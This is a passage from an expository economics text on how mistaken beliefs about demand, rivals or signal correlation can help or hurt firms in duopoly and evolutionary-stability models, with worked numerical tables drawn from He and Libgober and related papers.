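|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 | 13.33 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 15 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 13.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 10.67 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

In a market with slope r, an entrant earns at least the Nash payoff if it makes between 4/r and 8/r units. For slopes of 1 and 2, the ranges are 4 to 8 and 2 to 4, so they share only the quantity 4. If the slopes are further apart, the ranges don't overlap. When the slopes are very close, an entrant with one fixed wrong belief can earn more than the residents on average. In He and Libgober's example, the slopes are 1 and 1.001, and the entrant always believes the slope is ½.

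An entrant can reach the last column of the table if its model contains two illusions of control, one for each slope. Under the illusion for slope r, it believes that making q units earns a profit of 6 − r·q/2 per unit. Suppose the possible slopes are 1 and 2, and the entrant holds the slope-2 belief when the true slope is 1. It makes 3 units and expects a profit of 3 per unit. The residents respond by making 4.5 units, so the entrant's actual profit is 4.5 per unit, exactly what the slope-1 belief implies for an output of 3. The entrant therefore switches to the slope-1 belief and makes 6 units. If it instead starts with the slope-1 belief when the true slope is 2, it makes 6 units, the residents make nothing, and its profit per unit is zero. This fits the slope-2 belief, so the entrant switches to it and cuts its output to 3.

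The factor of two applies only to entrants that always make the same quantity, and many dogmatic entrants don't. A dogmatic entrant's belief about the game never changes, but the entrant can still respond to the residents' output, which differs between the markets. For example, an entrant might be certain that its unit profit is ½(4q′ − q), where q is its own output and q′ is its rival's. It thinks that its rival's sales raise its price, and its best response is to make twice as much as its rival. The resident then makes 3/r units and the entrant makes 6/r, which is the leader's quantity for every slope. The entrant therefore earns the Stackelberg payoff in both markets, however far apart the slopes are, without learning anything about demand.

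This works because the leader's output is twice the follower's whenever the goods are identical. If the similarity of the goods varied across situations, the same rule could earn the entrant less than the Nash payoff. At t = 0.5, with m = 12 and b = 1, an entrant that doubles the resident's output makes 8 units to the resident's 4 and earns 16, compared with a Nash payoff of 23.04.

### When entrants have to learn

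He and Libgober's Theorem 1 gives general conditions under which an entrant can beat the residents only by learning about the game. It assumes a finite number of situations, each with a symmetric Nash equilibrium and a single Stackelberg action. It also assumes that the residents have a single best response to that action in every situation. For each situation G, N(G) is the highest payoff in a symmetric Nash equilibrium, and S(G) is the Stackelberg payoff.

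One part of the theorem concerns entrants that can learn. It requires a finite number of actions, N(G) < S(G) in at least one situation, and two conditions on what the outcomes reveal:

- Situation identifiability: for any pair of actions, the probabilities of the outcomes are different in different situations.
- Stackelberg identifiability: suppose a player takes the Stackelberg action for G and its rival best responds. The probabilities of the outcomes are then different in G from what they are in any other situation.

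Under these conditions, there is a misspecified model against which the residents are fragile whenever every situation has a positive probability.

In the proof, He and Libgober construct a model with one illusion of control for each situation G. Under the belief for G, each action has the consequences it would have in G if the resident best responded to it, so the Stackelberg action for G looks best. They then adjust the probabilities slightly so that no two beliefs fit equally well and no outcome is impossible.

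Suppose the true situation is G, but an entrant holds the belief for another situation, H. The entrant takes the Stackelberg action for H, and the residents, who know the situation is G, best respond. The outcomes therefore match the belief for G almost exactly. Stackelberg identifiability means that the belief for H implies different outcomes, so it fits worse, and the entrant can't hold it in equilibrium. If entrants are rare enough, their few matches with each other don't change this. So in every equilibrium, entrants earn S(G) against residents in every situation G. If no tie among best responses spoils commitment to the Nash action, S(G) is at least N(G) in every situation and higher in at least one.

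The other part of the theorem concerns dogmatic entrants, whose beliefs amount to a fixed rule, b, for responding to a rival's actions. Let W(b, G) be the lowest equilibrium payoff for an entrant with rule b against residents in situation G. Each rule then gives a list of payoffs, one for each situation. Suppose that no list, and no weighted average of lists, is at least as high as N(G) in every situation. Then, for some set of probabilities that are positive for every situation, the residents are not fragile against any dogmatic entrant.

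The proof treats each list as a point in a space with one axis for each situation. The condition places the residents' point outside the convex set of all the weighted averages and every point below them. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface separates this point from the set, and the tilt of the surface gives each situation a weight. No weight can be negative, because the set extends downwards without limit. The weights, adjusted slightly so that all are positive, serve as the odds of the situations. At those odds, the residents' average payoff is higher than the average of W(b, G) for every rule b.

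This condition fails when identical-goods markets differ only in slope, because the doubling entrant uses one rule and earns more than N(G) in all of them. If no player's payoff depends on its rival, as at t = 0, the other part of the theorem doesn't apply. N(G) then equals S(G) in every situation, and no entrant can beat the residents, whether it learns or not.

### A game where no dogmatic belief is enough

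He and Libgober give an example with three actions and two equally likely situations, A and B, in which both parts of the theorem apply. Each player gets either a good outcome, worth 1, or a bad one, worth 0. The table gives a player's chance of the good outcome for each of its own actions and each action of its rival:

| Own action | A, rival plays 1 | A, rival plays 2 | A, rival plays 3 | B, rival plays 1 | B, rival plays 2 | B, rival plays 3 |
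|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

In the best symmetric Nash equilibrium, both players choose action 2 in A, for 0.3 each, and action 3 in B, for 0.4 each. If the residents play these equilibria among themselves, they average 0.35. An entrant that always takes the same action gets the following payoffs:

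| Entrant's action | Residents' reply in A | Entrant's payoff in A | Residents' reply in B | Entrant's payoff in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The Stackelberg payoff is 0.3 in A, where the entrant plays action 2, and 0.5 in B, where it plays action 1. An entrant that plays the same action in both averages less than the residents' 0.35.

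A dogmatic entrant can also vary its action with its rival's, as the doubling entrant did, but here that doesn't help enough. Its rule must include a response to action 3. If it answers 3 with 3, both players choosing 3 is an equilibrium in either situation, and the entrant averages 0.3. If it answers 3 with 2, it can end up with 0.14 in B, and it can't earn more than 0.3 in A, so its average is at most 0.22. If it answers 3 with 1, it can end up with 0.1 in A. He and Libgober cap its payoff in B at 0.55, the highest number in the table, which makes its average at most 0.325. But an entrant facing best-responding residents can't earn more than the Stackelberg limit of 0.5 in B, so its average is at most 0.3.

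Every dogmatic entrant that has an equilibrium in both situations therefore has an equilibrium in which it does worse than the residents. If its rule leaves it without an equilibrium in one of them, then by definition the residents are not fragile. But the residents are not necessarily stable. For example, a dogmatic entrant might be exactly indifferent between actions 1 and 2 when its rival plays 2. In one equilibrium it plays 2 in A and 1 in B, the residents play 2 in both, and it averages 0.4. It also has a worse equilibrium, because its rule must include a response to action 3, so the residents are neither stable nor fragile against it.

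An entrant that can learn reaches 0.4 in every equilibrium. Its model contains two illusions of control. Under the first, actions 1, 2 and 3 succeed with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, as they would against best-responding residents in A. Under the second, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.14 and 0.4, as in B. The entrant never chooses action 3, because action 2 looks best under the first belief and action 1 under the second. If it plays 1 in A, the residents answer with 3 and it succeeds 10% of the time, which fits the first belief, so it switches to 2. If it plays 2 in B, it succeeds 14% of the time, adopts the second belief and switches to 1. Once it plays 2 in A and 1 in B, its success rates of 30% and 50% match its beliefs exactly, so it has no reason to change.

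## Which wrong beliefs about demand help a firm, and which harm it?

An entrant can earn a leader's payoff without an illusion of control if it misjudges demand in the right direction and by the right amount. A firm that sets its quantity gains from believing that buyers respond more strongly to price than they do, while a firm that sets its price gains from believing that they respond less strongly. Both results require a rival that knows how the firm behaves and best responds to it.

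### How a firm learns when its model leaves out the truth

A firm can't see the demand curve, so it adjusts its beliefs to fit the prices it gets. If its model leaves out the true curve, no amount of data will lead the firm to it, because Bayes' rule never gives weight to a possibility that started with none. In 1966 the statistician R. H. Berk showed that, as data accumulate, such beliefs concentrate on the possibilities that fit best, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If prices vary around their average with normal noise of a known size, this divergence is proportional to the squared gap between the true average price and the one the firm expects, so the firm ends up with the demand line in its model that fits best by least squares.

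Unlike Berk's observer, a firm influences the data it learns from, because its output affects the price. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, therefore define an equilibrium in which each player best responds to whichever belief, among those its model allows, best fits the data that the players' strategies produce. They prove that if Bayesian players settle into steady behavior, that behavior is such an equilibrium.

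Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, give an example with sellers who have no rivals and no costs. Each can charge 2 or 10, and average sales are 42 minus 4 times the price, so charging 2 earns 68 and charging 10 earns 20. But the sellers are sure that the intercept is between 28 and 32 and that sales fall by 1.5 to 2.5 for each unit increase in price. If they all charged 2, they would sell so much that the best-fitting line they consider possible would be 32 − 1.5 times the price, and 10 would look better. If they all charged 10, they would sell so little that 2 would look better. In the only equilibrium, a quarter of them charge 2. Their best-fitting line is then 30 − 2.5 times the price, under which either price seems to earn 50, but they actually earn 32 on average.

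### Being sure of the wrong slope

He and Libgober apply this kind of learning to a duopoly with identical goods. Everyone in the population is certain of the slope of demand and learns the intercept from prices. The residents correctly believe that the slope is b, while the entrants believe that it is b̂.

Suppose that an entrant makes q units, a resident makes q′, and entrants are so rare that nearly all their data come from residents. Three conditions then determine what the entrant does:

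- **Fit.** The true average profit per unit is m − b(q + q′), and the entrant believes it is m̂ − b̂(q + q′). It can adjust m̂ until the two are equal, so it infers a margin of m̂ = m + (b̂ − b)(q + q′).
- **The entrant's best response.** Given its belief, the entrant makes (m̂ − b̂·q′)/(2b̂) units. At that quantity, the profit per unit that it expects is b̂·q.
- **The resident's best response.** The resident makes (m − b·q)/(2b) units, which leaves a true profit per unit of (m − b·q)/2.

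Because the belief fits, the profit the entrant expects per unit is the profit it gets. So b̂·q = (m − b·q)/2, and

q = m/(2b̂ + b).

This is the output in He and Libgober's Proposition 1. With m = 12 and b = 1, it gives:

| Slope the entrant believes in | Margin it infers | Its output | Resident's output | Its payoff | Resident's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.52 | 23.04 |
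| 1 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 1/4 | 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 1/10 | 2.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The row for ½ is easy to check. The firms make 9 units between them, so the true profit per unit is 12 − 9 = 3. A line with a slope of ½ that passes through 3 at 9 units starts at 3 + 4.5 = 7.5. If the unit cost is 8, the entrant thinks the highest price is 15.5 when it is really 20. With the resident making 3 units, the entrant believes that making q units will earn it

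q(7.5 − ½(q + 3)) = q(6 − q/2),

which peaks at 6.

That formula is also the leader's payoff curve. If the entrant makes one more unit, the price falls by 1 while the resident's output is unchanged, but by only ½ in total once the resident has cut its output by half a unit. The entrant's slope matches this eventual effect, not the immediate one. If the entrant tested its belief by making 7 units until the resident had adjusted to 2.5, its unit profit would fall from 3 to 2.5, as it expected.

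Overestimating the slope always hurts, because the entrant cuts its output and the resident produces more in response. Underestimating it helps until b̂ falls below a quarter of the true slope, and the helpful range is narrower when the goods are less alike. A calculation like the one above shows that the entrant earns the most when b̂ = b(1 − t²/2), and at least its Nash payoff when b̂ is between b(1 − t²/2)² and b. At t = 0.5, the best b̂ is 0.875 and the range starts at about 0.77. An entrant that believes the slope is ½ makes 6.5 units and earns 21.4, compared with 23.04 at Nash.

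A Stackelberg leader that knew the margin but thought the slope was ½ would make 12 units and earn nothing. It already allows for the follower's response, so underestimating the slope makes it overproduce. The entrant takes the resident's output as given, and its error makes up for ignoring how the resident will respond.

The benefit also depends on what the entrant can learn. If it is certain of the true margin, 12, and of a wrong slope, b̂, and never revises either, it makes 8/b̂ − 4 units. A slope of 0.8 earns it 18, but a slope of ½ makes it produce 12 units and earn nothing. An entrant that can revise its estimate of the margin would see lower profits than it expected and become more cautious about demand, so it can tolerate a much larger error about the slope.

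Whether optimism or pessimism about the margin helps an entrant depends on whether it already knows the slope or learns it from prices. An entrant that knows the slope is 1 and is certain of the margin does best with the optimistic belief that the margin is 15, which leads it to make 6 units. An entrant that learns the slope from prices does best with the pessimistic belief that the margin is 7.5. Under that belief, it can explain a unit profit of 3 at a total output of 9 only if the slope is ½, so it also makes 6 units.

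### Small errors, large errors and open minds

He and Libgober compare small departures from the truth with large ones. If entrants can be wrong about the slope by at most 0.1, their most profitable belief is a slope of 0.9, which earns them 16.5. They need an error of ½ to earn 18. A small underestimate always raises profit, but a large one can go past the most profitable belief, as the last row of the table shows.

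Fudenberg and Lanzani also distinguish small changes from large ones, but their decision-makers have no rivals, so a false belief can't earn anything by changing how others act. It persists only if the beliefs that might replace it lead to worse choices. In the two-price example, suppose a few sellers start to consider a slightly wider range of slopes and intercepts. They mostly revise the slope upwards, charge 2, and earn 68, so their way of thinking spreads.

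The outcome can differ if the original ranges are 3 to 10/3 for the slope and 33 to 40 for the intercept. In one equilibrium, 35 out of 36 sellers charge 2 and the average payoff is about 67. These sellers mainly can't explain how much they sell, so those with slightly wider ranges revise the intercept upwards. Their new belief fits the data better, but it leads them to switch to a price of 10 and earn only 20.

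A large change can fail in the same way. Fudenberg and Lanzani describe workers who think that tax is proportional to income, although income above a threshold is taxed much more heavily. These workers choose an effort of 5, when 4 would be best. Suppose that some of them drop the assumption of a constant rate and fit a curve instead. Because their incomes are mostly close to the threshold, where the rate rises sharply, they conclude that it rises like this everywhere and cut their effort to 3. After tax and the cost of effort, workers earn about 2.5 at an effort of 3, 2.8 at 4 and 2.6 at 5, so those who fit a curve end up worse off than those who still assume a constant rate.

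Knowing the truth would have helped both the sellers and the workers. In the quantity game, however, the residents know the truth and earn less than the entrants. The entrants in the table earn more because they rule out the true slope. Entrants who consider other slopes as well as the true one may gain nothing, because they can still learn the truth and play like residents.

In the running example, data from residents alone can't separate the slope of demand from its intercept, because a steady total output of 9 gives only one point on the demand curve. Both 12 − Q and 7.5 − Q/2, where Q is total output, give a unit profit of 3 there. If two entrants who believe in the second line meet, each makes 5 units, and they expect a unit profit of 2.5 but get 2. Unit profits of 3 at 9 units and 2 at 10 units imply a slope of 1, which entrants will adopt if they are open to it, while those certain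 of ½ can only lower their estimate of the margin.

### When the other firm is wrong too

In He and Libgober's equilibrium, players know that demand is the same whoever they face, so they fit a single belief to all their matches and use it against both types. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium between two types, each type would instead draw its conclusions about demand only from its matches with the other type.

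The difference affects what two entrants with a slope of ½ do when they meet. If entrants are rare, they use the margin of 7.5 they inferred from residents, and each makes 5 units and earns 10. If they learned only from each other, they would infer a margin of 7.2, and each would make 4.8 units and earn 11.52.

These entrants earn more than the residents at every share of the population because, unlike entrants that always make 6 units, they produce less when they face each other. When almost everyone is an entrant, entrants average 11.52, while a remaining resident faces rivals making 5.6 units and earns 10.24. The error can therefore spread to the whole population, and everyone then earns less than the 16 the residents earned at the start.

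Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, found the same trap in a model of a financial market with two informed traders. An overconfident trader may earn more than a rational opponent, and more than he would if he were rational, because his overconfidence works like a commitment in a Cournot duopoly. *On the Impacts of Overconfidence under Information Diversity* describes it as a commitment to trade more. For some parameter values in Kyle and Wang's model, two funds choosing managers face a prisoner's dilemma, and both hire overconfident ones.

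The running example gives a game of this kind if each firm can hire a manager who knows the slope or one who is certain that it is ½, and the two firms always face each other. Firm 1's payoff comes first:

| | Firm 2's manager knows the slope | Firm 2's manager believes in ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's manager knows the slope | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| Firm 1's manager believes in ½ | 18, 9 | 11.52, 11.52 |

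Each firm earns more with the mistaken manager, whatever the other does, and both would earn more if neither hired one.

Kyle and Wang's result contradicts an older argument that *Overconfidence and Market Performance* traces to Armen Alchian in 1950. The argument is that people who act irrationally earn less, so they either learn or are replaced by more rational people. This holds for a lone decision-maker who knows the truth, but it can fail in a duopoly, because a rival who sees that a firm is committed to a large output will cut its own.

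A wrong belief about the rival may also help a firm. Heller and Winter studied biased-belief equilibria, in which the two players' biases are best replies to each other. They found that in games with strategic substitutes, players in such an equilibrium engage in wishful thinking, unless their action is the highest or lowest possible. In the quantity game, this means each firm believes its rival produces less than the rival actually does.

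If one firm in the running example underestimates its rival's output by d units, and the rival has correct beliefs, the firm makes 4 + 2d/3 units. It earns the most when d is 3, where it makes 6 units and the rival makes 3. If both firms underestimate each other by d, each makes 4 + d/3 units, and their profits fall as d rises. When d is 3, each makes 5 units and earns 10. If their errors differ, the firm that underestimates its rival by more earns more. For example, firms with errors of 3 units and 1 unit earn 15.1 and 9.8 respectively. Heller and Winter show that errors of up to about 3.4 units on both sides can persist in equilibrium, where each firm can earn as little as 9. No biased-belief equilibrium in this market gives the two firms a higher joint profit than the Nash equilibrium.

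The Nash outcome is not stable if both firms perceive each other accurately, because either could gain from wishful thinking. Heller and Winter found that it can survive if each firm believes that the other makes its Nash quantity, 4, whatever the other really does. Ignoring the other's actual output protects a firm from being exploited, because a rival that expands to 6 units earns 12 instead of 18 when the firm keeps making 4.

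### Why price setters gain from the opposite mistake

Berman and Heller (2020), in *Naive Analytics Equilibrium*, study firms that misjudge how sensitive their customers are to price. In their main example, two firms have no costs, and each sells 20 − x + 0.8x′ units on average, where x is its own price and x′ is its rival's. Each firm experiments with discounts to learn how much a lower price raises sales, but its staff offer the discounts on slow days, when they have time to put up the signs. Suppose the discount is 5, and demand is 1 unit above average on good days and 1 unit below on slow days. The discount adds 5 units, but a naive analyst who compares days with and without it finds a difference of only 3, and so estimates 60% of the true sensitivity.

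A firm that acts on this estimate charges more. The profits below are Berman and Heller's, with firm 1's first:

| | Firm 2's analyst is right | Firm 2's analyst is naive |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's analyst is right | 277, 277 | 351, 287 |
| Firm 1's analyst is naive | 287, 351 | 375, 375 |

Hiring the naive analyst again raises a firm's profit whatever the other firm does, but now both firms gain. If only one firm is naive, it raises its price from about 17 to 22, and its rival responds by raising its own to 19. The naive firm earns more than before, but less than its rival, which benefits from the naive firm's higher price without losing sales.

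This price setter and the quantity setter with a slope of ½ both underestimate how strongly the market responds to their own choice, but they make opposite mistakes about buyers. The quantity setter thinks one more unit lowers the price by only ½. A price cut of 1 would then bring in 2 more units, so it thinks buyers are twice as sensitive to price as they are. The price setter thinks they are only 60% as sensitive as they are. If it instead thought they were twice as sensitive, it would charge 10.4 and earn 218, compared with the 277 it earns with a correct estimate.

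Which beliefs help a firm depends on how its rival responds. A rival that sets quantities cuts its output when the firm produces more, so a belief that leads the firm to produce more is useful. A rival that sets prices raises its price when the firm does, so a belief that leads the firm to charge more is useful. Berman and Heller prove that when firms settle on biases that are best replies to each other, every firm earns more than at Nash if actions are strategic complements. If actions are strategic substitutes, every firm earns less in a symmetric equilibrium of this kind than in a symmetric Nash equilibrium.

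For two firms with linear demand, they find that each firm's estimate settles at a fraction √(1 − t²) of the true sensitivity. In their example, t is 0.8, which gives the 60% in the table. The formula also works for quantities, since the payoffs have the same form. With m = 12, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the fraction is about 0.87. Whether the firms set prices or quantities, each sells 5.07 units at 4.39 above cost and earns 22.28. This profit is between the 21.33 that price setters earn at the Nash equilibrium and the 23.04 that quantity setters earn at theirs.

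Identical goods are the extreme case. If both managers in the quantity game know the slope, either firm would do better with a manager who believes it is ½. If the rival's manager believes ½, a firm's best belief is ⅓, which raises its profit from the 11.52 it would earn by also believing ½ to 12. If the rival's manager believes ⅓, the best belief is ¼, and further responses move the beliefs towards zero. Both firms' profits also shrink towards zero, and their outputs approach the 6 units each that they would make if both tried to lead.

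Heller and Winter find a similar contrast for beliefs about the rival. Wishful thinking helps price setters too. They expect the rival to charge more than it does, and both firms' profits rise. In one example, the Nash price is 1 and each firm earns ½. A firm that sees its rival charge s, for s between ½ and 2, believes that the rival charges 2s − 1. Its best response to this imagined price is s, so it matches the rival's real price. The rival gains nothing by undercutting such a firm, and if both firms have this belief, they can each charge 2 and earn 1. When one firm sets a price and the other a quantity, optimism about the rival no longer helps, and the equilibrium beliefs are pessimistic, again leaving aside players at the limits of what they can choose.

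Berman and Heller point out that firms often behave as if customers were less sensitive to price than they are. They think the mistake lasts because firms dismiss analysts when profits are low, and naive analysts bring higher profits. But careless firms would make the same mistake, because anyone who ignores why discounts are offered on slow days will underestimate their effect. A market in which the careless mistake lowers profit would be a better test. If the staff in the example offered discounts on busy days, the naive analyst would find an effect of 7 units instead of 5. A firm that acted on this estimate against a well-informed rival would earn 254, less than the 277 it would earn with a correct one, so selection should remove the overestimate but not the underestimate.

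## What changes when firms have private signals about demand?

When demand varies and each firm has only its own noisy signal of it, a firm can also be wrong about how much its rival knows. An entrant that overestimates how similar its rival's information is to its own can earn more than residents with correct beliefs, but only if the entrant also has to learn how strongly output affects the price. The Stackelberg limit still caps the entrant's advantage, at about 0.05% of profit in the main numerical example from the literature.

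### The game

The 2022 version of He and Libgober's paper adapts a market that Xavier Vives analysed in 1988. In each match, chance draws a demand level, ω, from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Firm i sees a signal, s_i = ω + ε_i, and chooses a quantity. The price is then

P = ω − r·½(q₁ + q₂) + ζ,

where ζ is a random shock and r is the amount by which one more unit of average output lowers the price. (He and Libgober call r an elasticity, though it is a slope.) Making q units costs ½q², so each extra unit costs more than the last. Prices and quantities can be negative, in which case the market pays firms to take the good away. That is an odd feature, but it keeps all the formulas linear.

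The error in each signal mixes a part that both firms share, z, with a part of the firm's own, η_i:

ε_i = (κ·z + (1 − κ)·η_i)/√(κ² + (1 − κ)²).

When κ is 0 the errors are independent, and when κ is 1 the firms see the same signal. The divisor keeps the signals' accuracy the same at every κ. The correlation between the errors is about 0.16 at κ = 0.3, so κ is not itself that correlation.

Firm i's strategy is a number, α_i, which it multiplies by its signal, s_i, to set its output. He and Libgober compare this to a manufacturing process that automatically adjusts production to each day's information. The firm knows its rival's α but not its rival's signal, so it estimates the rival's output from its own signal. Given s_i, the rival's signal is ψ·s_i on average, where ψ rises with κ and reaches 1 when κ is 1.

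An entrant with a wrong belief about κ still estimates demand correctly, because its best estimate of ω is γ·s_i and γ doesn't depend on κ. But it misjudges what its rival has seen, and therefore what its rival thinks demand is. He and Libgober call overestimating κ projection bias and underestimating it correlation neglect. They take no position on where such errors come from, but they mention one possible source of correlation neglect. Hansen, Misra and Pai showed in 2021 that when several firms' algorithms run price experiments in the same market at the same time, the results may be correlated even though the firms treat them as independent.

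### The Stackelberg limit still applies

Averaged over all signals, firm i's profit is

E[s²]·α_i(γ − ½(1 + r)·α_i − ½rψ·α_j),

where E[s²] is the average squared signal. Apart from this constant factor, it is the payoff of a linear-quadratic quantity game in which α takes the place of quantity. The margin is γ, the own slope b is (1 + r)/2 and the cross slope g is rψ/2, so

t = rψ/(1 + r).

This is below 1 because the rising cost of production adds to the own slope but not to the cross slope, and because the rival acts on a signal that only partly matches the firm's own.

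Residents know an entrant's α and best respond to it, so the entrant again can't earn more than the Stackelberg payoff. Unlike the followers in Gal-Or's study of informed leaders, a resident can't learn anything from the entrant's output during a match, because both firms choose at the same time.

He and Libgober's Proposition 4 says that a small projection bias helps an entrant that has to learn r. One step in the proof shows that an entrant gains by raising α a little above the Nash level. Residents respond to α with (γ − ½rψα)/(1 + r), so the leader's payoff curve, leaving out E[s²], is

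α(γ − ½(1 + r)α − ½rψ·(γ − ½rψα)/(1 + r)).

Its slope is

γ − (1 + r)α − ½rψ·(γ − rψα)/(1 + r).

At the Nash equilibrium, α is a best response to itself, which means that γ − (1 + r)α = ½rψα. Using this to replace γ in both places leaves a slope of

r²ψ²α/(4(1 + r)).

The curve's slope at the Nash strategy is positive and equals g²/(2b) times the leader's output, as in any linear-quadratic quantity game. The rest of the proof shows that an entrant with a slight projection bias raises its α.

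### Why projection bias makes a firm aggressive

Projection bias has two opposite effects on an entrant's output. The direct effect is that the entrant produces less after a high signal, because it expects its rival to have seen a high signal too and to produce a lot.

The indirect effect comes from what the entrant learns about r. Because its rival's signal is less like its own than it thinks, its rival produces less after a high signal than it expects, and the price stays higher. The entrant doesn't see its rival's signal, so it concludes that output has little effect on the price. Its estimate of r is

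r̂ = r(α_i + ψα_j)/(α_i + ψ̂α_j),

where ψ̂ is the value of ψ it believes in. With projection bias, ψ̂ is above ψ and r̂ is below r. A firm that thinks its output hardly moves the price produces more.

The indirect effect is larger, because learning from prices cancels the direct effect. Let p be the average price per unit of signal. The entrant adjusts r̂ until its belief fits the prices it sees, so it expects the correct p whatever it believes about its rival's signal. It then raises α until the price of one more unit, minus the loss from selling its other units more cheaply, equals the cost of making it:

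p − ½r̂·α_i = α_i, or α_i = p/(1 + ½r̂).

The belief about correlation now matters only through r̂. The entrant is in much the same position as one that underestimates the slope of demand in a market without signals.

He and Libgober plot the case where r = 1, κ = 0.3, and ω and the signal errors each have variance 1. Then γ is 0.5 and ψ is about 0.578. Suppose an entrant believes κ is 0.47 and meets residents whose α is 0.218. With correct beliefs, its best response would be 0.219. Projection bias alone would lower this to 0.211, but the entrant also comes to believe that r is 0.92, which raises its best response to 0.223.

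The table extends this calculation to other beliefs about κ. It compares an entrant's profit with the residents' profit when entrants are rare. The last column is for entrants that are certain of the true r.

| κ the entrant believes in | r it infers | Its α | Profit if it learns r | Profit if it knows r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.216 | −0.07% | +0.045% |
| 0.3 (correct) | 1 | 0.218 | 0 | 0 |
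| 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.223 | +0.045% | −0.29% |
| 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.228 | 0 | −0.99% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.231 | −0.06% | −1.6% |

An entrant that learns r gains from projection bias up to a κ of about 0.66. At higher κ the entrant produces too much, which is why Proposition 4 covers only small errors. Correlation neglect instead makes the entrant overestimate r, produce less, and earn less than the residents.

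The proposition also requires that price shocks be large enough and that the entrant's model allow a wide enough range of beliefs about r and the size of the shocks. A wrong κ implies the wrong amount of variation in prices, but the entrant attributes the difference to shocks, so its model fits its data exactly as long as it meets only residents.

### When entrants already know r

An entrant that is certain of the true r can't misjudge it, so only the direct effect remains. Projection bias then makes the entrant cautious, and the residents take advantage by producing more. According to Proposition 6 in the 2022 paper, correct beliefs are evolutionarily stable against a small projection bias. In the table, an entrant that believes κ is 0.47 earns the most when it has to learn r, but the same belief costs it 0.29% when it knows r. An entrant that knows r and neglects correlation completely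 earns almost as much as the Stackelberg limit allows.

The entrant's prices are still higher after a high signal than it expects, but it is certain of both r and κ, so it does not revise either. Knowing one more true fact about the market therefore leaves it worse off than an entrant with the same bias that has to learn.

In *Higher-Order Beliefs and (Mis)learning from Prices*, He and Libgober (2025) still find that exaggerating the correlation between signals helps firms whose beliefs about r are flexible and harms those whose beliefs are dogmatically correct. In 2022 this game was one application of their general framework. It now has its own paper, and the 2025 version of the general paper instead uses the simpler duopoly in which entrants misjudge the slope of demand.

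The 2022 version also changes the stability test, comparing payoffs with the entrants' share of the population set to zero rather than to a small positive number. In the game with signals, entrants that sometimes meet each other can no longer fit all their data exactly, because their matches with each other and with the rest of the population imply different values of r. But the 2022 paper shows that as the entrants' share shrinks to zero, any limit of the equilibria is an equilibrium at zero share. Near the correct κ there is only one such equilibrium, so an entrant with a strict advantage there keeps it when its share is small enough.

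### When r varies

In Proposition 7, r varies across situations. For any upper limit on r of at least 3, there is a probability distribution of r under which no entrant with a fixed belief about r and κ can beat the residents. But entrants that learn r and have a suitable projection bias beat the residents under any distribution, as long as r is not always zero.

The proof uses a market in which r is usually 0 and occasionally high. When r is 0, output doesn't affect the price, and the best α is γ. An entrant that is certain that r is positive produces too little. One that is certain that r is 0 does as well as the residents most of the time, but produces far too much when r is high.

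Suppose that r is either 0 or 3, with κ = 0.3 and the same variances as before. Here are the average profits:

| | r = 0 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.25 | 0.0422 |
| Entrant certain that r is 0 | 0.25 | −0.51 |
| Entrant certain that r is 3, with the correct κ | 0.016 | 0.0422 |
| Entrant that learns r but believes κ is 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.0423 |

When r is 0, output has no effect on the price, so the learning entrant has no effect to misread. It correctly infers that r is 0 and matches the residents. It earns about 0.14% more than they do when r is 3.

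He and Libgober's proof makes the high value of r very rare, but it needn't be rare in this example. An entrant with a fixed r and κ can gain at most 0.0001 over the residents when r is 3. To gain anything in that case, it has to hold beliefs that make it lose at least 0.149 when r is 0. Even if r is 0 only one time in a thousand, no such entrant can beat the residents.

Proposition 7 doesn't cover every dogmatic belief, though. A stranger one can succeed, as with the entrant that always doubles its rival's output. In this example, an entrant would reach the Stackelberg limit at both values of r if its belief led it to choose an α equal to 0.008 plus 0.984 times its rival's α. That choice would seem best only if the entrant thought its rival's output raised the price. Proposition 7 is more persuasive as a comparison of ordinary mistakes, because the learning entrant needs only one plausible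 error rather than a set of illusions of control designed for each situation.

### How much can a biased entrant gain?

With r = 1 and κ = 0.3, t is about 0.29. A leader's gain, t⁴/(8(2 − t²)), is then 0.00045, so no entrant can earn more than about 0.05% above the residents. An entrant with projection bias can reach this limit only if it believes that κ is 0.47, which means it thinks the correlation between the signal errors is 0.45 when it is 0.16.

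He and Libgober's definition of fragility requires only that entrants earn more than residents, even if the advantage is tiny. The same is true of their Proposition 11, which extends the analysis to other games with private signals. The test there is whether a slight error makes the entrant's rivals change their play in a way that helps the entrant. With random matching and rare entrants, those rivals are the residents. The effect of the error on the entrant's own choice drops out because that choice is already optimal under correct beliefs. The proposition is a strong result about the direction of selection, since correct beliefs can resist all small errors only in special cases, such as when a rival's actions don't affect a firm's payoff.

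Entrants with such a small advantage would spread very slowly. If each type's numbers grow in proportion to its profit, and entrants keep the largest possible advantage throughout, they need about 5,000 generations to grow from 0.1% of the population to 1%. Any other disadvantage worth more than 0.05% of profit would stop them. For example, if an entrant that believes κ is 0.47 learned the true r from another source, it would lose more than six times what it had gained from its bias.

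Firms trying to copy their more successful rivals would also have trouble seeing the advantage, because profits depend so much on luck. Even without price shocks, the standard deviation of a resident's profit from one match is about 2.5 times its average profit. A firm would need roughly 31 million matches to bring the standard error of its average profit down to the size of the entrant's largest possible gain. In He and Libgober's model the population is so large that luck averages out, but in a real industry with a few hundred firms it would not.

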